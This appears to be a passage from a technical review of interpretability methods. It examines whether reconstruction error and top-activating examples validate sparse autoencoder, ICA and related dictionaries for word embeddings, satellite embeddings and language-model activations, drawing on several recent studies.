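The ten fish at (1, 0) and ten metals at (0.6, 0.8) illustrate this defence. The two singular vectors reconstruct every item exactly if each item can use both. If each item can use only one, the singular vectors leave an error of 4, while a dictionary with one atom for fish and one for metals has no error. Under this limit, the dictionary with the smaller error is the right one.

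### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the defence on data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 atoms and about 20 active per vector, to match the data's number of features and sparsity.

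The four kinds differ in how they limit the active atoms. TopK keeps the 20 largest weights for every vector. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch, so some vectors can use more atoms than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. Matryoshka is a version of BatchTopK that must also reconstruct the data from only the first part of its dictionary.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of active components.

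In a second version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of the vectors and the rarest in about 3 in a million. This is closer to real data, where some concepts are far more common than others. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. At these frequencies, the rarer half of the features accounts for less than 1% of all activity, so a dictionary could leave out all 1,600 of them and its error would barely rise.

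Explaining 71% of the variance is not low error here. The vectors were exact sums of the true features, so the true dictionary with the right weights would explain 100%, and the missing 29% already suggests that the learned dictionaries or their weights are wrong. But this shortfall does not explain why TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others with the same explained variance.

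Korznikov and colleagues also trained the same four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data with correlated features, where the errors were lower. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest atom, so 1 is perfect.

| SAE | Variance explained with 20 active atoms (%) | Recovery | Variance explained with 100 active atoms (%) | Recovery |
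|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7 | 0.644 | 94.7 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4 | 0.441 | 88.9 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9 | 0.322 | 89.1 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3 | 0.309 | 84.0 | 0.375 |

Among SAEs with the same number of active atoms, those with lower error recovered the true features better in every case except one near-tie. This supports a modest form of the defence, that error helps to rank dictionaries of equal sparsity. It does not support treating a particular percentage of explained variance as a sign of success. BatchTopK with 100 active atoms explained 89% of the variance, but its atoms were on average a poor match for the true features.

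### When the limit is too strict

Ranking by error also fails if the limit on active atoms is too low. Suppose the first coordinate stands for food and the second for French, with ten words about food at (1, 0) and ten French words about food at (1, 1). If each word may use only one atom, the true dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the French words only as food or only as French, and its total error is 10. Replacing the French atom with the mixture (1, 1) reduces the error to zero, but leaves no atom that stands for French alone.

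Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. Their artificial data had 50 perpendicular features whose activations were correlated, with 11 active on average. An SAE with 11 active atoms learned the features exactly. With only 5, every atom mixed several features, yet the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary under the same limit. They also proved that when the limit is below the true number of active features, small changes to the true dictionary can always reduce the expected error, so training moves away from it.

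Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem. An atom for French poetry might include a negative amount of Harry Potter, because seeing one makes the other less likely. Correcting the limit later did not fully fix the problem. An SAE that started with 2 active atoms and moved gradually to 11 still had many wrong atoms at the end, while one that started with 20 recovered.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct number. In Gemma-2-2B, the number chosen this way also gave the best results in sparse probing, which tests how well a few atoms identify a category. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active atoms. If they are right, published comparisons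 of error at matched sparsity often use so few active atoms that a wrong dictionary can have lower error than the right one. Having too few active atoms cannot explain the failures in the first experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, because they set the limit to the true number.

### Random dictionaries for Gemma and Llama

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE performs if part of it cannot learn. They trained three restricted versions:

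- A fixed dictionary, in which the atoms are random and only the encoder learns.
- A nearly fixed dictionary, in which each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- A fixed encoder, in which the directions that determine when an atom is active are random, and only the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

For Gemma-2-2B, each SAE had 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active on average. The table shows the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 50%. The editing test swaps atom weights between two cities, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

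| Model | Version | Variance explained (%) | Probing with one atom (%) | Probing with five atoms (%) | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained | 85.2 | 72.1 | 84.9 | 0.720 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Nearly fixed dictionary | 78.5 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 0.728 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fixed dictionary | 57.0 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 0.554 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fixed encoder | 47.5 | 63.8 | 73.1 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fully trained | 80.5 | 76.6 | 87.4 | 0.533 |
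| Llama-3-8B | Nearly fixed dictionary | 69.9 | 75.2 | 84.8 | 0.519 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed dictionary | 42.6 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed encoder | 42.4 | 71.3 | 79.8 | 0.492 |

The restricted versions also had many readable atoms. GPT-4o-mini was given written descriptions of the atoms and asked to predict whether a passage would activate each one. Its predictions were correct 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE on Gemma and 88% of the time for the nearly fixed dictionary. With the fixed encoder, about 30% of the atoms still scored above 70%.

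The nearly fixed dictionary is the most striking case but the weakest control. An atom that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. It could consist of 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a true feature, giving it a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, compared with the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an atom has practically no chance of matching a given feature closely, but a partial match may be enough to make it readable and useful. When they required a similarity of 0.95 with the starting direction, explained variance fell to 69%, while probing accuracy was 64% and the editing score was 0.68.

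The fully fixed dictionary is a cleaner test, and it left about three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE in both models. It still contained some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its atoms from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. When the atoms were drawn evenly from all directions instead, the dictionary explained only 43% of the variance in Gemma. But a single atom from the fixed dictionary identified categories almost as well as a single trained atom, probably because the dictionary is so large that some of its 73,728 random directions will line up with almost any category by chance.

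The editing results are less convincing than they look because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. In one Llama run, a JumpReLU SAE with a fixed dictionary explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing in the probing test, yet its editing score was 0.485. All the Llama editing scores in the table are close to that, and so is the fixed dictionary's score on Gemma. Only the Gemma results for the nearly fixed dictionary and the fixed encoder show that an SAE with random parts can support useful edits.

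Across all the models, layers and versions, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than those with random dictionaries in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at single-atom probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Reconstruction error thus separated trained dictionaries from random ones more reliably than the tests that are supposed to measure meaning. But a dictionary can improve on a random one without its atoms being the model's concepts. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, when most atoms still pointed close to their random starting directions, and 86% at the end of training. Most of its accuracy therefore came from learning how to use almost random atoms.

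### Satellite embeddings

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar comparison on data where they could check a feature's meaning against maps. They used AlphaEarth and Tessera, models that turn a year of satellite images into an embedding for every 10-metre square of land (64 numbers in AlphaEarth, 128 in Tessera). The SAEs had 1,024 atoms, with 16 active per square on average. The random dictionary had the same size and sparsity, but only its encoder was trained.

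Benson and colleagues used the first 16 PCA components and fitted ICA and NMF with 16 components each. For NMF, they first subtracted the minimum of each dimension. The last column shows how many of 159 classes from existing maps, such as cropland or lakes, could be told apart from other land in AlphaEarth by at least one feature. For that column, PCA, ICA and NMF each had all 64 components.

| Method | AlphaEarth variance explained (%) | Tessera variance explained (%) | Map classes matched |
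|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 32.5 | 12.4 | 151 |
| PCA | 69.6 | 51.9 | 153 |
| ICA | 69.6 | 51.9 | 149 |
| NMF | 68.4 | 50.3 | 139 |
| Random dictionary | 77.5 | 53.4 | 129 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97.3 | 91.9 | 140 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 97.0 | 91.4 | 146 |

PCA and ICA have the same error because their components span the same subspace. The trained BatchTopK SAE left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random dictionary, so training improved the atoms as a set. But the number of matched classes does not follow the error. The original coordinates had the largest error and matched more classes than either SAE.

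A feature that matches one map class may also match many others. To measure how specific the features were, Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 groups, such as forest, water and built-up land, and counted how many groups each feature aligned with. The median was 12 groups for the original AlphaEarth coordinates and 9 for the principal components. Of the Matryoshka SAE's features, 88% aligned with at most one group, but so did 89% of the random dictionary's, so the SAE did no better than random on this measure.

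The scoring rule explains why. A feature aligns with a group if, for at least one of its map classes, a random square from the class has a higher weight than a random square from elsewhere at least 65% of the time, counting ties as half. (A feature that is reliably lower on the class also counts.) Suppose a feature is active on a share a of the squares in a class and nowhere else. It wins whenever it is active on the square from the class, and ties otherwise, so its score is

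a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.5 + a/2.

To reach 0.65, the feature must be active on at least 30% of the class. With 16 of 1,024 atoms active at a time, an average feature is active on only 1.6% of all squares. A feature that is active on 1.6% of a class and nowhere else scores 0.508. Most sparse features therefore align with nothing, regardless of what their atoms are. Of the 88% in the Matryoshka SAE, 8 percentage points were features that aligned with exactly one group and 80 were features that aligned with none. A feature that aligns with no group might represent something the maps leave out, or it might not represent anything a person could name.

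Training did improve another score, which measures whether the places where a feature is strongly active look alike in satellite images. Every trained SAE did better on average than the random dictionaries. But if the score of a feature that is equally active everywhere is counted as zero, the random dictionaries still reached 83 to 87% of the trained SAEs' score on AlphaEarth and 64 to 66% on Tessera.

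The SAEs' low error also depended partly on broad regional differences. In AlphaEarth, 91% of the variance lies between different patches of land 640 metres wide, rather than within them. The six Matryoshka features with the largest share of the squared weights accounted for 40% of the total. For five of the first six principal components, the closest atom in the dictionary belonged to one of these six features. Benson and colleagues conclude that such features mainly record where a place is.

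How well a random dictionary reconstructs the data depends heavily on the embeddings. AlphaEarth has only 64 dimensions, so using 16 active atoms, a quarter of that number, makes reconstruction fairly easy. On Copernicus-FM, another set of satellite embeddings with 768 dimensions, a random dictionary with 1,024 atoms and 16 active explained only 12% of the variance, while a trained one explained 87%. An explained variance of 80% could be unremarkable for one set of embeddings and impressive for another, and telling which requires a comparison with a random dictionary fitted to the same set.

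### Language models with random weights

Another control is to train the SAE normally but randomise the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the models as they were before training.

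SAEs often reconstructed the activations of these random models about as well as those of the trained ones. In the largest model, the scores for automated descriptions of SAE atoms also overlapped between the random and trained versions. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. Reconstruction and description scores were both usually much worse in a further control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

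This last result suggests that readable atoms can come from the tokens themselves. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still gives the same token similar activations each time. An SAE can reconstruct much of those activations with atoms that each respond to one token, and "the word 'river'" accurately describes such an atom. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how many different tokens activated each atom. In trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

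The difference in later layers suggests that SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But neither low error nor a good description score shows that an atom reflects something the model learned. The problem is more direct for a token table, because every row belongs to a single token from the start.

They also trained SAEs on GloVe word embeddings and on random normal vectors with the same mean and variance. At a given sparsity, the gap in explained variance between the two was smaller than the corresponding gap for artificial data built from sparse features. So GloVe embeddings may be less like sums of a few features than the artificial data on which researchers often test SAEs. But the comparison used only one random seed, and the small number of word vectors may have limited the training.

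### Different seeds, different atoms

Low error with few active atoms does not identify the true features, because two SAEs can achieve both and still learn different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched atoms between the SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the atoms and their encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their atoms in Pythia-160M and 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's atoms appeared in none of the others.

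An atom that appears in only one run can still have a convincing description. One such atom responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10. It may represent a real pattern that the other SAE did not capture, but it can hardly be a necessary unit of the model if an equally trained SAE works without it.

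Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 SAEs on GPT-2. They used a looser test that compares only the atoms, and on average an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Some atoms nearly always reappeared, while a smaller group almost never did. The table gives the share of atoms that reappeared in at least 95% of runs (stable) and in at most 5% (unstable). The SAE in the first row limits its active atoms with a penalty on the weights.

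| SAE | Active atoms | Variance explained (%) | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weights | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

Among the TopK SAEs, those with lower error had fewer stable atoms. They also had more active atoms, which allow more ways to build the same vector, so the lower error itself may not be the cause. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the best TopK SAE with a third as many unstable atoms, so error does not determine stability. TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data but is among the least stable here, so success in those tests may not carry over to real activations.

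Removing the unstable atoms barely affected the explained variance or GPT-2's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable atoms did much more damage. Many of the unstable atoms responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, they lay in nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 features reliably, but learned different atoms for the plane each time. Sparsity therefore determines much of the basis, but leaves part of it as arbitrary as the choice of singular vectors that share a singular value.

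Agreement between runs is good evidence only if the runs are independent. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to SAE training that makes different seeds agree more, but attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to shared starting weights. If atoms stay close to their starting values, as Korznikov and colleagues observed early in training, two SAEs with the same starting weights will agree even if they have learned nothing. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from the same seed.

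Measuring stability across independent seeds reveals a failure that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, although many atoms still had good descriptions.

### What the error can rule out

If every embedding is a sum of at most s atoms, the true dictionary can reach zero error with s atoms per item. A large error at that sparsity therefore shows a fault, which may lie in the dictionary, in the encoder's choice of codes, or in the assumption that embeddings are sums of a few atoms. A more thorough search for codes can test the encoder. If the error stays large, the dictionary does not fully describe the embeddings at that sparsity.

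Dictionary size alone doesn't explain a low error if a random dictionary with the same number of atoms, both in total and active, has a much higher error. The SAEs on AlphaEarth pass this test easily. If an SAE failed it, its error would be no evidence that its atoms had learned anything. The comparison should also cover several limits on the number of active atoms, because the better of two dictionaries can have the higher error if the limit is too low.

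PCA passes the same test on AlphaEarth, even though its median component aligned with nine groups of concepts. When Benson and colleagues let each square use its own 16 largest of the 64 components, PCA explained 88% of the variance, compared with 77.5% for the random dictionary. The first 16 components alone explain less than the random dictionary, which rules out the idea that the same 16 directions are enough for every place.

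## Can the most strongly activating inputs give a basis vector its name?

A dictionary doesn't come with names for its basis vectors, even if it reconstructs embeddings far better than a random dictionary does. The inputs that activate a basis vector most strongly are a good source of guesses, but a label that fits all of them can fail on all other inputs.

### From scores to a label

Liu and Han set out a careful procedure for naming their ICA directions, and most of it applies to any basis vector:

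1. Score every item on the direction. A token table gives one score per token. Activations give one score per token occurrence, which the annotator reads together with the surrounding text.
2. List the highest-scoring items. If scores can be negative, list the lowest-scoring ones separately, because the two ends may need different names.
3. Propose a short label that fits the list.
4. Look at items from the middle of the range, near zero and at the opposite end.
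5. Write new inputs that should activate the direction if the label is right, and closely matched ones that should not, and score them all.
6. Revise the label until it predicts the results, or record the direction as unclear.

Liu and Han's annotators looked at inputs in the middle range of activation only when the pattern seemed ambiguous. This saves time, but a second meaning is easy to miss when the top inputs fit one pattern neatly.

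The choice of score also matters when basis vectors are not perpendicular. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0) for fish and (0.6, 0.8) for metals. A metal then has a projection of 0.6 on the fish vector, but that vector has zero weight in its code. Ranking inputs by projection would make the fish vector appear to respond to metals too.

### A neat label that the middle range refutes

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) published unusually full evidence for a few atoms from a Llama 3.1 70B dictionary in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. They sampled snippets at random from several ranges of scores, not only the highest. They describe atom 17002 as responding to offers of help, particularly with students' homework.

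| Score | Subject of the snippet |
|---|---|
| 2.90 | Online homework help |
| 2.45 | The same passage, a few words earlier |
| 2.35 | Support that makes studying convenient |
| 2.13 | Help for businesses, and the importance of location |
| 2.07 | Software libraries that rarely change |
| 1.13 | A physics formula for the delay of a pulse |
| 1.06 | Venture funding for new companies |
| 0.93 | A Japanese mathematics teacher |
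| 0.90 | A company's understanding of its customers |
| 0.71 | Trusted and experienced tutors |
| 0.00 | Nerve fibres after seizures |
| −0.71 | Screening for prostate cancer |

"Homework help" fits the top three snippets. However, the first two come from the same passage the researchers recorded the atom from, so they were almost bound to score high. Further down, the ranking doesn't match the label, because venture funding and the physics formula both score higher than tutors.

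A broader label, such as "offers of help to students or businesses", covers most of the snippets with positive scores, but not the software libraries or the physics. The next step would be to test the possible labels on new sentences. Some would mention homework without offering help, and others would offer help with something else, such as a leaking roof. The atom's recorded token is the word "a", so a third group should contain "a" but neither homework nor help. If only the offers scored high, the broader label would remain plausible. If the scores showed no pattern, the atom should be labelled "unclear".

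Even if the original label is restricted to scores above 2, the software libraries are still an exception. The reason for restricting it is that weak scores may just be noise, and Leask and colleagues say that small scores are hard to interpret, as they are in SAEs. This example shows how a label can fail, but it doesn't show how often labels fail, because the researchers picked the atom by hand and the published snippets are few.

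### An audit of 150 ICA directions

Liu and Han provide better evidence about how often labels hold. They drew 50 directions at random from each of three models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, including directions from the token tables. Annotators tried to name the end of each direction that had the strongest score, and they labeled 142 of the 150 directions, 127 with high confidence. About a third of the directions responded mainly to particular words, while others responded to short phrases, spelling, sentence structure, topics or repetition.

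The following pairs from GPT-2 Small show how the annotators tested labels. The rank compares the direction with all the others at the same token, ignoring signs. A negative score counts as a success for the labels "after" and "citation" because they describe the negative end of their directions.

| Label | Input | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | "The puppy ran after the ball." | −22.7 | 1 |
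| After | "The puppy ran through the ball." | 1.5 | 21 |
| Gaming language | A tank and healers in a video game | 16.4 | 1 |
| Gaming language | A similar sentence about a manager and a team | −0.3 | 471 |
| Scientific research, citation | A formatted reference to a paper | −16.0 | 1 |
| Scientific research, citation | An ordinary sentence about the same paper | 0.1 | 639 |

A second expert then wrote new pairs of prompts for all 127 high-confidence labels. The results supported 121 and partly supported the other 6. In total, 112 labels scored at least 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

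The second expert also made many labels more specific. "Scientific research, citation" became "scientific reference-title final period", because the direction responds to the punctuation of a reference rather than to research as a subject. The new label is still not exact, since the direction also ranked first for "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021).", which has no title.

These tests are much stronger evidence than a list of top items, because a small change to a sentence made the score drop sharply, as expected from the label. The audit probably still overstates how easy directions are to name. The second expert knew the first label before writing the prompts, and people with a hypothesis in mind tend to write clear examples of it. The sample also left out directions that had not settled during fitting, and it included no random directions, so nobody knows how many of those equally patient annotators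 would have named convincingly.

Six of the eight unclear directions had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 1.2 or less, compared with only one of the 127 with high-confidence labels. Liu and Han found in all three models that strongly non-Gaussian directions generally need less context, which they think makes them easier to name. To measure how much context a direction needs, they took about 20 strong examples of it and cut each text down to its last token, then its last two, and so on up to 11. They recorded the shortest piece that kept the direction among the 15 strongest, with the same sign.

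If a direction's trigger is the word "after", the word appears in every top example. One Gemma direction responded when the text referred back to one of two alternatives, and it needed about nine tokens of context on average. A reader of short snippets could easily miss such a pattern. Top examples are therefore most useful for identifying directions with simple, local triggers, which are not necessarily the most important directions in the model.

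Too much context can also mislead an annotator. Liu and Han followed the word "bank" through a paragraph that ends with a bank "of earth holding the river in place". Several of GPT-2's directions for finance and business were strong at this last "bank". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it had not yet reached the words that settle the meaning. A river appeared earlier in the paragraph, but the final sentence had so far described only a bank with "counters, accounts, and vaults". An annotator who had read the whole sentence might wrongly decide that the finance directions also stand for rivers.

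### Labels and scores from language models

Dictionaries can have tens of thousands of atoms, too many to label by hand. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods that use language models to do the labeling. The best-known method scores a description by how well a language model can predict activations from it. The Pythia-70M comparison of sparse dictionaries with ICA used this method, which comes from a 2023 OpenAI project on the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In that project, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

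Later researchers have proposed many other scores, and each is blind to something:

| Score | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: predict the strength of each activation | Getting the strongest activations right | Weaker activations with another meaning |
| Detection: predict whether a passage activates the direction | Covering both strong and weak activations | How strong they are, and anything outside the sample |
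| Input test: compare inputs that fit the label with others | Labels whose examples reliably score high | Other things that activate the direction |
| Output test: change the direction and watch the model's output | Labels that predict its effect | What activates it |
| Similarity to a reference label | Agreement with a known answer | Errors in the reference, which often does not exist |
| Human rating | Plausible and clear labels | Whatever the examples shown to the raters leave out |

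Suppose a direction scores 10 on passages about fish, 5 on passages about ships and 0 on everything else. The top items are all fish, so a language model labels it "fish". In a sample of five fish passages, five ship passages and ten others, the label predicts 10 for the fish and 0 for the rest. The simulation score, a correlation, is a high 0.87, even though the label misses half of the active passages. Detection accuracy is 75%, because the label is wrong about the five ship passages. An input test that compares fish sentences with unrelated ones gives a perfect result, since ships would rarely appear among the unrelated sentences.

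The language models that write and judge the labels also introduce errors. Feldhus and Kopf note that descriptions are often too broad and change with the prompt and the model that writes them. A high simulation score may also reflect how good the predicting model is at finding patterns. Heap and colleagues found with randomised language models that a description can score well even when the direction reflects nothing the model has learned.

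Liu and Han tested some published labels for SAE atoms with their own prompts. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such atoms, described one Gemma atom as responding to positive affirmations and encouragement. The atom scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty, and 77.0 when they changed the woman to a man. It scored 40.75 on a sentence about a man who is passionate about cars, football and video games. Liu and Han conclude that "gendered narrative" is a closer description. Gender does matter, but changing the hobbies lowered the score more than changing "she" to "he", so their label may be incomplete too.

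Feldhus and Kopf recommend more tests that change a direction and check the effect, as Shafran and colleagues did for semi-NMF. They also point to newer methods that can give a direction several descriptions. For the fish and ships direction, listing both would be more accurate than choosing one.

### Automated word intrusion

The word intrusion test needs no label. Musil and Mareček automated it with language models and ran it on 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings of news and parliamentary text. For each end of a direction, they combined four of its top words with an intruder that scored high on another direction. They tested the models on each set five times, rotating the words, and counted it as a success if the models found the intruder at least three times.

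| Basis | People (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word2vec coordinates | 31 | 28 | 27 |
| PCA | not tested | 27 | not tested |
| ICA | 42 | 46 | 51 |

If only one end of each direction has a theme, a score of about 50% is close to the best possible. The ICA directions were clearly more coherent by both human and model scores, which supports using models for this kind of comparison. But the two columns are not on the same scale, because a person who guesses is right 20% of the time, while a model that guessed independently each time would get at least three out of five right only about 6% of the time.

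The human answers also show that people readily see themes that are not there. For the original coordinates, all three annotators agreed on a wrong word in 12% of the tests and on the intruder in 9%. For ICA, they agreed on a wrong word in 8% and on the intruder in 19%.

The test measures only whether a direction's top words are coherent. Musil and Mareček gave the human judges the four most extreme words and gave GPT-3.5 four words drawn from the top 20. The fish and ships direction would pass both versions if its top 20 words were all names of fish.

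### One direction, several data sets

The most strongly activating inputs also depend on which data set a researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron or a combination of neurons can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something much more complex. BERT's neuron 221 appeared to change its meaning from one data set to another. The top sentences for random directions looked about as patterned as those for neurons, and annotators tended to read too much into the patterns.

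Bolukbasi and colleagues partly blame the data, because an ordinary collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a direction adds a value for music to a value for dates. Its top sentences would be the most musical ones in a collection of song reviews with few dates, and the ones with the most dates in a history textbook. Two careful annotators, each working from one of these convincing lists, would give the direction different names, and both would be wrong because the direction combines music and dates.

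"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" also attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. The triangle example shows how geometry alone can produce a coherent list. Ten fruits lie at one corner, ten tools at another and ten cities at the third, so unless a direction points exactly halfway between two groups, its top ten items all come from one group. Every direction within 60 degrees of the fruit vector has only fruits in its top ten, and "fruit" would be a good name for all of them. A coherent list shows that similar items lie close together, but gives little reason to prefer one direction to its neighbours.

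This is a serious objection to naming a direction from one list, but some names are still useful. Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions that kept their meaning across data sets, and they recommend testing every hypothesis on several. In static word embeddings, coherent lists are also harder to get by chance. The original word2vec coordinates scored far below ICA in the intrusion test, so not every direction there produces lists as coherent as ICA's. A token table also lets a researcher rank the entire vocabulary instead of a sample.

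Liu and Han's 2026 audit addresses part of the objection. Its prompts were new sentences, and the controls often kept the grammar while changing the topic, so the labels described more than the top examples. But Liu and Han used a single text collection to fit the activation directions and find those examples. They did not follow Bolukbasi and colleagues' recommendation to repeat the search on another collection.

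Another defence of top items is that strong activations matter more, but weaker activations can outweigh them if there are enough of them. If contributions to a direction are measured by their squared size, one fish passage with a score of 10 counts as much as four ship passages with a score of 5. With 20 ship passages for every fish passage, ships would account for 83% of the total, but the direction would still look like "fish" to anyone who read only the top of the list.

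### Atoms with names of their own

Some researchers avoid naming atoms afterwards by choosing atoms that already have names. Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, applied sparse coding to 300-dimensional English word embeddings, using the embeddings of 3,000 common words as the dictionary instead of learning one. Eleven extra vectors represent properties such as capital letters, plurals and the past tense. A word's code can then be written as an equation, such as "carbon" equals 0.79 nitrogen plus 0.30 fossil plus 0.13 wood, along with smaller terms and grammatical ones.

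Templeton found that this dictionary had only slightly higher reconstruction error than a learned one at the same sparsity. Sparsity itself increased the error much more. The table gives the share of word analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", that each version solved. The learned dictionary comes from the earlier sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues.

| Version | Nonzero weights per word | Using the codes (%) | Using the rebuilt embeddings (%) |
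|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 300 | 88 | 88 |
| Learned dictionary | 136 | 65 | not reported |
| Named atoms | 127 | 50 | 83 |
| Named atoms | 20 | 20 | 33 |

The loss depended on the task. A simple classifier judged whether film reviews were positive with 86.5% accuracy using 20 nonzero weights per word, compared with 85.4% using the original embeddings. Having about 3,000 columns instead of 300 may have helped.

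In a word intrusion test with five words, people found the intruder 31% of the time for the original coordinates, 77% for the learned dictionary and 80% for the named atoms. Showing them the atom's name raised the last figure only slightly, to 84%, so most of the improvement over the original coordinates came from sparse coding.

Leask and colleagues apply the same idea to activations with a method called ITDA. It goes through a collection of text and reconstructs each activation from a few atoms already in the dictionary. If the error is above a threshold, it adds that activation as a new atom, named after the passage and token that produced it. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error.

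ITDA needs about 1% of the data and training time of an SAE, which made it practical for Llama 3.1 405B on a single consumer graphics card. To measure the accuracy lost, Leask and colleagues replaced a model's activations with their reconstructions and checked how much worse the model predicted text. ITDA generally did better than the oldest kind of SAE but worse than TopK SAEs on Pythia models, and substantially worse than the available SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Liu and Han also found that it did worse than ICA at identifying categories from a few directions.

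A clear advantage of such names is that they mean the same thing in every model. Leask and colleagues measured the overlap between dictionaries as the number of passage-and-token pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. The overlap was 0.56 to 0.59 between separately trained copies of the same GPT-2 model, and 0.46 to 0.47 between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. Comparing SAE atoms would have required rotating one model's space to match the other's, but comparing these pairs did not.

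However, naming an atom after the source of its vector does not show what the atom contributes to other items. Templeton's atom for "shall" has "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby" as its top words, so it seems to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone. Suppose the first coordinate represents the future and the second represents formality, with atoms for "will" at (1, 0) and "shall" at (1, 1). A purely formal word at (0, 1) is then coded as "shall" minus "will", so it has a weight of 1 on "shall" even though it has nothing to do with the future. An atom's meaning in a code therefore depends on which other atoms are available to add or subtract.

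ITDA's names are even more ambiguous because each one contains a whole passage. When Leask and colleagues decomposed an activation from a patent about cameras, the decomposition gave one of the larger weights to an atom from a passage about pregnancy and labour pains. Both passages contain the word "information", which probably explains the match. Someone who read only the atom's name might conclude that the model connects cameras with childbirth. A researcher would have to score other items on the atom to guess what it represents, then test the guess with new sentences, just as they would for an atom without a name.
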